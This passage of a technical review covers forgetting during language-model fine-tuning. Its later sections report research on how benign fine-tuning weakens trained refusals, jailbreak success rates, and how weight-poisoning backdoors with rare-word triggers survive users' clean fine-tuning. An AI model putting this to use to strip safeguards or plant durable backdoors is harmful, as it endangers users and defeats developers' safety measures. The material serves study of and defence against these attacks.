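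Smaller weights might explain part of the benefit. Han and colleagues found that strong decay shrank the weights. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the scale of the weights, so at the same fine-tuning learning rate, a model with smaller weights changes more in relative terms. The benefit also appeared when they compared each model at its best fine-tuning settings, which counts against this explanation, though the highest learning rate they tried was only six times the lowest.

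Han and colleagues suggest other reasons. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal activity. The matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to had lower rank, and the model fitted its training data less closely. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, since strong decay changed all three properties together.

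Han and colleagues also compared scores on five common-sense and language benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on reasoning. Models that learned the new tasks better tended to have higher final scores on these benchmarks, but their scores sometimes dropped further from where they started. Strong weight decay could also lower accuracy before fine-tuning, leaving less to retain. In the longer-trained OLMo-2 model, average benchmark accuracy at that point was 61% with a coefficient of 0.1 and 56% with 1.0.

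### Weight decay during fine-tuning

The same 216 models include some fine-tuned with decay coefficients of 0, 0.1 and 1.0. Han and colleagues used the models to study pretraining decay and did not isolate the effect of decay during fine-tuning, but their settings make it possible to calculate how much an unused weight should shrink. The table assumes three epochs, as in their other experiments, and a learning rate that warms up and then falls to zero along a cosine curve.

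| Dataset | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Shrinkage, λ = 0.1 | Shrinkage, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleScaling (54,484 examples) | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 2,554 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| MetaMathQA (395,000 examples) | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 18,516 | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| MetaMathQA (395,000 examples) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 37,031 | 10.5% | 67% |

At a low learning rate and a typical coefficient, weight decay barely changes an unused weight, even over thousands of steps. It matters only when a high learning rate, a long run and strong decay are combined. The 67% figure comes from a coefficient ten times the usual pretraining value.

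Weight decay also cannot have caused much of the forgetting in language-model experiments. Rofin and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all observed substantial forgetting in full fine-tuning without weight decay. Marek and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 in most of their 2026 experiments. With that coefficient and a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, weight decay would take about 3.5 million steps to halve an unused weight.

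These calculations don't show whether moderate decay has indirect effects, for example by changing the size of the weights relative to Adam's steps. Measuring such effects would require fine-tuning runs that differ only in weight decay, followed by tests of both old and new abilities.

### Decay toward the pretrained weights

Decay toward the starting point (L2-SP) should protect old abilities, but with a typical weight decay coefficient it would have almost no effect, just like ordinary decay. If it works like AdamW's decay, each step pulls a weight back by ηλ times its displacement. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps would undo at most 0.01% of a given displacement. If the gradients push a weight steadily in one direction, λ would have to be about 100 to reduce its total movement over those steps by 37%.

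When the penalty is part of the loss instead, its strength depends on the size of the task's gradients, so this calculation does not apply. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) tested this form in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss of RoBERTa, an older language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They examined calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right.

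Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was fairly well calibrated at predicting masked words. With 15% of the tokens masked, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy ranged from 2.7 to 7.5 percentage points across seven datasets. Fine-tuning it to recognise duplicate questions made it overconfident on unfamiliar text. After three epochs, its average confidence was nearly 100% on Wikipedia passages, to which the task did not apply.

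L2-SP, LoRA and Mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values at each step, all gave better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, especially on data from outside the training domain. This suggests that staying near the pretrained model preserves something useful, although calibration on a new classification task is only indirect evidence that the model has kept its old abilities.

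There is weaker evidence that L2-SP protects larger language models against forgetting. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on medical calculations, this kind of penalty recovered far less general ability than a lower learning rate did, though a stronger penalty might have done better.

He et al. got their best calibration by constraining the model's outputs. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they also kept training it to fill in missing words and penalised the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. Marek et al. later used a similar penalty in their replay experiments.

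## Evidence from inside networks on whether old behaviour is erased or hidden

Fine-tuning can erase an old ability, so that the weights no longer contain what it needs, or merely hide it, so that the network could still do the old computation but no longer uses the result. Test scores look the same either way, but the difference matters because a small further change may bring back a hidden ability, or a hidden fault such as a suppressed backdoor. In Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, traces of French remained after the model had stopped writing French well, which suggests that hiding does happen. Feature-drift angles cannot distinguish hiding from erasure, because they measure how much a network's activity has changed and not which abilities survive.

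### Small transformers with known abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) whose abilities they knew in advance. They wrote some abilities directly into the weights with Tracr, software that translates a short program into a transformer. They trained other models on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. In the main experiment, these models learned to count how often a given letter, most often *a*, occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned them to count only *b*, at either a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate.

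In some or all of the fine-tuning examples, depending on the run, the string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this to an intact ability a wrapper. Models that had rarely been trained to count b's in pretraining soon became bad at counting a's, especially when the shortcut was common, but it was unclear whether they had lost the ability.

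In one test, the researchers pruned the network, deleting the neurons whose removal most improved its ability to count the letter a. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to revive this old ability, and performance on the new task fell. This is the most convincing of their tests because deleting a dozen neurons could hardly create the ability to count from nothing, although choosing the neurons requires old-task data and is therefore a mild form of training.

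A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a network's internal activity. After fine-tuning, linear probes usually recovered the number of a's about as well as they had in the pretrained model. Their accuracy dropped only when the model had rarely practised counting b's in pretraining and was fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. But a probe can find information that the network does not use for the old task. Here, a model that relies on the shortcut needs the number of a's to solve the new task, so it may keep computing that number even if it can no longer report it.

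In the Tracr models, attention maps show which letters the network draws information from. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the models still attended to the letter "a". The higher rate changed this pattern, but only when the data contained no shortcut.

In the last test, Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again and recorded how long it took. Models that had often practised counting "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely practised it took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and then learned to count "a" needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The models with little practice therefore had only a modest advantage over the control.

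Fast relearning does not prove that a network kept the old ability. In the two-weight linear model, one step of SGD at η = 0.5 takes the fine-tuned weights from (3, 1) to (2, 0), which restores the correct output on the old task. But one step at the same rate also takes a model that never learned the task from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives the correct output too. Relearning speed is evidence only when compared with a suitable control, and even then the fine-tuned model may have kept generally useful features rather than the ability itself.

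The lower learning rate clearly left more of the old computation in place. However, every run lasted 10,000 steps, so the models being compared had not learned the new task equally well. Models with little practice at counting b learned to do it without the shortcut only at the higher rate, and only if some training examples lacked the shortcut. The old ability survived so well at the lower rate partly because the models had not really learned a new one.

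Jain and colleagues also tested language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this retraining, a model fine-tuned at the higher learning rate and a control that had never seen twists in pretraining both included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from only a few stories, but fine-tuned models relearned faster than the control under every method tried.

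### Facts that a model can no longer recall

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that fine-tuning seems mainly to make shallow edits to what a model already has. Later experiments on factual knowledge support this for the first stage of forgetting but not for all of it.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one set of facts and then a second. Within the first 150 steps of the second task, its accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the first set and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies saved during the first 150 steps and to 96% in copies saved at the end of the second task. This is a better relearning test than most because retraining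 on some facts cannot teach a model unrelated ones. The facts the copies recalled must still have been in the weights.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that when a model was trained on new facts alone, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered, and then declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the facts but preserves their positions relative to one another. Normalisation inside the network removes this shift once the model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the permanent loss.

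Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse in a transformer trained on synthetic data. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe, because they change what the model can recall. They also show that the same run can both erase and hide old behaviour, on different timescales. Rofin and colleagues' feature-drift angle would largely miss the common shift, because they subtracted the average activity before computing the angle.

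A related effect appears in larger models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning shifted the models' activity in a consistent direction that revealed the subject, even on unrelated text. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, so some of the damage to other abilities was reversible. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift. The paper therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor guides to the effects of broader fine-tuning.

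### How rounding can keep a weight exactly the same

Hidden abilities are easier to understand if many of the old weights never changed, and the number format used to store them can prevent them from changing. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven bits for the fraction. Between each power of two and the next, it can represent only 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, so the gap between neighbouring values is 1/64 divided by 128, or about 0.00012. Rounding returns the weight to its previous value unless an update is larger than half that gap, about 0.00006.

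If the only copy of the weights is in bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 does not change after a thousand Adam steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With exact arithmetic, it would have moved by 0.01, half its size. Bfloat16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes, so a weight of 0.002 does change at this learning rate. A low rate can therefore freeze the larger weights while the smaller ones continue to train. Ordinary weight decay has no effect here because rounding cancels any change smaller than about one part in 512, and with λ = 0.1 each step should shrink a weight by only one part in a million.

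Most training software avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a format whose gaps are 65,536 times smaller. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the network computes with a bfloat16 version of it. Small updates then add up until the rounded value changes. For the weight of 0.02, seven steps of 10⁻⁵ in one direction are enough. Rounding still hides changes to weights that move only slightly over the whole run. If gradients have random signs, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ typically move a weight by about 0.00003, too little to change the rounded value. At 10⁻⁵, they move it by about 0.0003, which is enough.

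Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each step of reinforcement learning in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values did not change from one step to the next. The median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, and at that size bfloat16 rounding erases a step this small. Higher rates changed more weights, but rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable.

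### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Changes add up over a whole run, but many weights can still end at their starting values. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They attribute this difference mainly to training on answers close to the model's own outputs, and suggest that the difference could explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better.

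They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵, which misses some real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a test suited to bfloat16 to newer models and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Both tests therefore show that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, although the exact figures depend on the test and the models.

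Several experiments suggest that low learning rates and rounding are the main reason reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of this sparsity disappeared. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, as one would expect if small updates accumulate in a master copy of the weights.

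The most controlled comparison comes from Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained a model with a billion weights to match the output probabilities of a larger one, on text that either the small model or the large one had written. After 150 steps with AdamW, the results depended far more on the learning rate than on who had written the text:

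| Learning rate | Weights that moved by less than 10⁻⁶ | Change in average score on seven old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 85% to 90% | at most 1.3 points |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% to 60% | down 11.2 to 14.0 points |

Rounding alone could produce roughly these shares of unchanged weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a median size of 0.012, the value Miahi and Belilovsky measured in a similar model, and rounding cancels any update smaller than 1/256 of the weight, about 89% of weights would stay the same at the lower learning rate and 48% at the higher one. This estimate assumes that cancelled updates do not accumulate. Sparsity may therefore be a by-product of the low learning rate, which also limited forgetting, and may not itself have protected anything.

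The learning rate does not fully explain why SFT changes weights more than reinforcement learning does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same rate and amount of data for both methods, and SFT still moved the weights much further. A measurement in *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) may account for this. During SFT, each new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as Adam's running average of earlier ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. During reinforcement learning, the similarity was about zero. Steps in the same direction move a weight further, so far more weights would cross a rounding boundary in SFT at the same learning rate. The SFT figure is surprisingly high for noisy batches and is worth checking in other models.

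The optimiser also affects how many weights change. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, AdamW left about 91% of the weights unchanged and plain SGD left 99.99%, with nearly the same average test score. Adding momentum to SGD did not alter the share of unchanged weights. They suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise cancel.

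Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse, but argue that it cannot be the full cause because their software keeps master copies in float32. They think the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning toward particular weights. As evidence, they found that five runs on different data changed overlapping sets of weights, with an overlap in one layer of 55% to 60%, against 37% to 47% by chance. Rounding would produce some of that overlap, since the same small weights are the easiest to change in every run. Rounding can also hide small total movements even when there is a master copy. The small size of those movements still needs an explanation.

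Counting unchanged weights is also not enough to tell whether an old ability survives. In Piskorz and colleagues' runs at the higher learning rate, more than half of the weights barely changed, yet old abilities got much worse. In Jain and colleagues' models, a few neurons were enough to suppress an ability that the rest of the network could still carry out.

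## How fine-tuning settings affect trained refusals

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue almost any text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models with and without this later training on 330 harmful requests. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version to none. The figures for Gemma-7B were 85.4% and 2.1%.

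Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken trained refusals. They may be easier to lose than most abilities because they depend so much on how an answer begins. The Llama chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the pretrained version start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The two versions' token probabilities also differed most over the first few tokens. Ordinary instruction data teach a model to begin with the answer itself, which probably makes those first tokens less likely to form a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including that refusals rely on a small share of the weights and that fine-tuning quickly pulls a model back toward its much larger pretraining data.

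### Harmless data at the recommended settings

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on public instruction datasets. For Llama they used the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4, acting as judge, rated as harmful:

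| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

They then tried a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, 32 and 16 on Alpaca. Higher rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, which they attributed to larger and less stable updates. But a run with batches of 16 makes eight times as many updates per epoch as one with batches of 128. With the higher rate as well, the learning rates summed over the run are 20 times as large. The comparison therefore shows that aggressive training weakens refusals, but not whether the cause is the noise of small batches or the amount of training. The amount of training cannot be the only cause,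 because extra epochs did not necessarily produce more harmful answers.

Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data preserved some of the model's refusals, much as replay helps preserve other abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. Adding 250 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered the rate after fine-tuning to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 gave a similar rate of 22.1%.

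Researchers have since seen refusals weaken in other models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, among others. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same weakening after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and computer code, and treats it as a case of catastrophic forgetting. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that some harmless examples weaken safety far more than others.

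### How much better settings help

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with AdamW and no weight decay, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation sums the gradients from several batches before each update, so it has nearly the same effect as a larger batch. They trained for more epochs with gentler settings, since the models learn more slowly that way.

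Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation tended to preserve refusals. After training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of 520 harmful requests with the default settings and 4.6% with the best settings. On Alpaca, tuning the settings reduced the share from 18.5% to 8.1%. The effect of more epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of unsafe answers stayed high however long training continued, while at 2 × 10⁻⁵, further epochs lowered it from 15.6% to 8.6%.

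The data could matter even more than the settings. The model gave unsafe answers to 0% of the requests after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, and to 0.2% after training on 50,000. Orca resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than Dolly or Alpaca did, but Kim and colleagues consider the similarity too low to explain the result.

It is less clear whether the gentler runs learned as much. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and instruction following scored from 1 to 10. The best settings raised the score from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and lowered it from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. But Llama-2-7B-Chat could follow instructions before this training, so a run that barely changed the model could do well on MT-Bench. This is again the problem of comparing runs at unequal progress. Extra epochs solve it only if the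 test can detect how much of the new data the model has learned.

The same problem may explain an apparent conflict over batch size. Joshi and colleagues found that small batches did no extra harm at low learning rates, while Kim and colleagues favour large ones. Adam's steps are about the same size whatever the batch size, so over a fixed number of epochs, training with larger batches takes fewer steps and moves the model less. This smaller movement could account for some of the benefit of large batches to refusals.

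The safety measure counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!" as well as "I cannot", so a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" would pass. However, GPT-4o's average harmfulness rating also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale of 1 to 5 for Dolly, so the gain is not just an artefact of the list.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue the opposite, that gains in capability unavoidably reduce safety. In their theory, the limits of the trade-off depend on how similar the datasets are, how far their contexts overlap, and the shape of the safety loss around the trained weights. Kim and colleagues' results do not refute this, since they did not measure learning on the new data directly and some safety was still lost on Alpaca even at the best settings.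 Their results do show that commonly used settings can be far from the best available trade-off. For the same reason, claims that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning have depended on the settings tested.

Using different learning rates for different parts of the network may also preserve refusals better than using a single rate. *Towards Secure Tuning* (2024) proposes finding the parts of a model that can change without weakening refusals, then training those at the standard rate and the rest at a lower rate.

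### Averaging the weights during training

Kim and colleagues' own method keeps an exponential moving average of the weights. After each update, it computes

θ̄ₜ = ρ θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) θₜ

where θₜ are the current weights, θ̄ₜ is the average, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The average starts at the original weights.

They call this "parameter momentum", but it is not the momentum in SGD or Adam. An optimiser's momentum averages past gradients, which changes the next step. Weight averaging combines past values of the weights and, as the formula stands, does not alter the training path. The user trains as usual and keeps θ̄ at the end instead of θ.

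The table compares the results of this method and others, as percentages, after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. A-GEM uses extra safety examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them.

| Method | Unsafe answers, direct requests | Unsafe answers, jailbreak prompts | Success on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Best settings found | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
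| LoRA | 3.7 | 44.4 | 73.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 | 43.9 | 67.6 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 |

Weight averaging was the only method that greatly reduced unsafe answers without making the model noticeably worse on harmless prompts. Better settings helped much less against jailbreaks than against direct requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, averaging reduced unsafe answers to direct requests from 63.5% to 3.1%, but 70.6% of jailbreak prompts still succeeded. Part of the benefit of better settings may have come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

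The formula does not explain these results well. Kim and colleagues give ρ as 0.1 in describing their set-up and as 0.25 in the experiment comparing values of ρ. Even at 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates, and if the weights are moving steadily, the average trails them by only a third of a step. The averaged model should therefore be almost identical to the ordinary one. If training instead continued from the average each time, the method would roughly amount to cutting the learning rate by a quarter, a smaller change than others Kim and colleagues had tried.

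The software may have mixed in the fixed original weights at every update, which would act as very strong decay toward the starting point. With ρ = 0.25, the weights would stay within about three updates' distance of where they began. This would fit the finding that 2.7% of answers were unsafe with mixing at every step, compared with 12.7% with mixing at every tenth step. It would not explain why the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29 at ρ = 0.4, when the model should have been even closer to the original. An ordinary penalty on changes to the weights lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and did not lower it on Alpaca.

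Averaging the final weights with the original ones once, after training, is simpler and easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that giving the original weights a larger share led to fewer unsafe answers, while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. But in Lin and colleagues' medical experiments, where the task was new to the model, this kind of averaging lost much of what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

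### The first updates

If refusals depend on the opening tokens of an answer, the first few fine-tuning updates could remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B-Chat after each update while training it on harmful examples. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens of each answer, where the chat model had assigned high probability to a refusal. Within a handful of updates, the probabilities of those tokens moved far from their original values, and the model refused less often. In a separate test, they changed the fine-tuning objective to limit shifts in the opening tokens' probabilities, and refusals lasted longer. This test is better evidence than the measurements alone because it changes the supposed cause.

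Warm-up is an obvious precaution because it shrinks the early updates. With a linear warm-up over 20 steps, the first six updates add up to about one full-sized update instead of six.

Warm-up may only delay the loss of refusals, because it does not remove the gradient on the opening tokens. In Ibrahim and colleagues' long runs, the effect of warm-up on forgetting had nearly vanished by the end. Warm-up would have a lasting effect on refusals only if the run were short or if smaller early steps led the model to a different solution. The experiment used harmful examples, whose answers directly contradict refusals. Harmless data affect the same tokens less directly, so the damage may build up more slowly.

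### Are refusals lost before other abilities?

Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 removed its refusals, while its MT-Bench score declined only slowly. They also plotted the loss around the original weights and found a narrower, steeper valley for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Refusals may be more or less sensitive to fine-tuning than to random noise, because fine-tuning moves the weights in directions set by the new data.

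Joshi and colleagues tested two kinds of safety behaviour alongside seven other abilities after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows changes in percentage points at the settings their combined rule selected, which were learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16:

| Model and new task | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Following instructions | Mathematics | General knowledge |
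|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Science | −2.1 | −3.6 | −9.0 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolUse | −3.5 | −3.9 | −7.4 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | −12.0 | −10.9 | −22.9 | −19.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Science | −2.0 | −7.9 | −4.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ToolUse | −1.7 | −6.2 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bar exam | −6.4 | −17.7 | −2.2 | −19.6 | −0.2 |

Refusals of direct requests were more fragile than general knowledge, but in the smaller model, instruction following fell further than refusals did on all three tasks. The original models scored only 21.5% and 32.8% on resistance to jailbreaks, so a drop of a few points is a large relative loss. Training on the bar exam cut this score by about half in both models.

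These figures come from one selected setting per task, so they do not show which ability would fail first as the learning rate rises. At the highest rate tested, 10⁻⁴, scores on the five free-form tests, including the two safety tests, fell by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method. Multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8 points. Someone who monitors only multiple-choice scores could therefore miss a serious loss of refusals.

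### Longer training and unreliable judges

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that the damage can shrink as training continues. They used LoRA to fine-tune two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with one to eight billion weights, on five harmless datasets. Each run lasted five epochs, and they tested the model on 1,840 unsafe requests after each epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy on the new task mostly kept rising. By the end, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average.

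This resembles the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw in other abilities. It also means that a test after one epoch, like the one in 2023, may measure a model near its worst. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, so it is unclear whether a lower one would prevent the dip or only prolong it.

Because the data were not designed to teach refusals, the recovery suggests that the early training had hidden the refusals without erasing them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion after finding that fine-tuning left the shape of the loss on harmful content largely intact. But a model can also appear safer because it has become worse at writing any long answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave this explanation for why extra epochs did not always increase harm.

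Loss of ability can also make a model seem more harmful than it is. After Qwen3-4B had learned to answer science questions with a single letter, it often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, labelled many of these as unsafe, although a single letter is unlikely to help anyone do harm. The measured rate of harmful answers was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

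The choice of requests could reverse the conclusion even when the answers made sense. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more on another. The conclusion also depended on the definition of safety. Between the first and fifth epochs of training on Alpaca, the smallest Llama model came to comply with more unsafe requests, but Llama Guard rated fewer of its answers as harmful.

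## Security research: backdoors under later fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune models downloaded from someone else. An attacker may have planted a backdoor in such a model, so that it behaves normally until the input contains a chosen trigger. Security researchers study whether the backdoor survives when a user who is unaware of it fine-tunes the model on clean data, a case where forgetting is desirable.

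### Why clean data put little pressure on a backdoor

In the two-weight linear model, fine-tuning left w₂ unchanged because the new example contained no information about it. The same can happen with a rare trigger word. A text classifier such as BERT has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and uses it only when that token occurs in the text. If the trigger never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its embedding gets no gradient, so both SGD and Adam leave it as the attacker set it. Only weight decay shrinks it, far too slowly to matter at usual settings.

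The other layers do change, because they process clean text as well as triggered text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, estimate what one SGD step on clean data does to the backdoor. If g_clean is the gradient of the clean loss and g_bd is the gradient of the backdoor's loss (which is low when the trigger works), the backdoor's loss changes by about

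−η g_bdᵀ g_clean

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens.

### Poisoned language models and the user's learning rate

Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT that made it classify negative film reviews as positive when they contained a rare string such as "cf". They then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews for three epochs, using Adam. When the attacker had access to the user's dataset, every backdoor they tried still worked on 100% of triggered reviews. Company names such as Airbnb worked as triggers too. The table shows what happened to their most durable backdoor when they changed one setting at a time:

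| Change to the user's settings | Attack success, % | Accuracy on clean reviews, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 32) | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 91.3 |
| SGD instead of Adam | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 65.0 | 90.1 |

Smaller batches quadrupled the number of updates, which also quadrupled the sum of the learning rates over the run. The higher learning rate raised that sum by a factor of only 2.5, yet it was the only change that weakened the backdoor much. Step size therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of training, as in the experiments on ordinary forgetting. The weight decay test shows little because the coefficient was so small that, under AdamW's rule, a million steps would have shrunk an unused weight by 0.02%.

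Combining the higher rate with batches of 8 reduced attack success to between 40% and 63%, depending on how Kurita and colleagues had planted the backdoor. The same settings lowered accuracy by about two points whether or not the model had a backdoor; a model without one fell from 92.9% to 90.9%. Kurita and colleagues suggest choosing a learning rate just below the point where training fails, but this was unreliable in their own experiments. In offensive message detection, the most durable backdoor still worked every time at the higher rate, and in spam detection, training failed at any rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵.

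Later work on BERT also found that higher learning rates can weaken backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), backdoors of two earlier types worked at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, began to fade at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell below 50% success at 7 × 10⁻⁵. A third type survived until the rate was too high for the model to learn the new task. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that, of the hyperparameters it tested, only the learning rate had a marked effect. The choice of weights to train can also matter. In one of that paper's comparisons, attack success was 45.8% with one tuning method and above 95% with the other four.

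### Defensive fine-tuning of image classifiers

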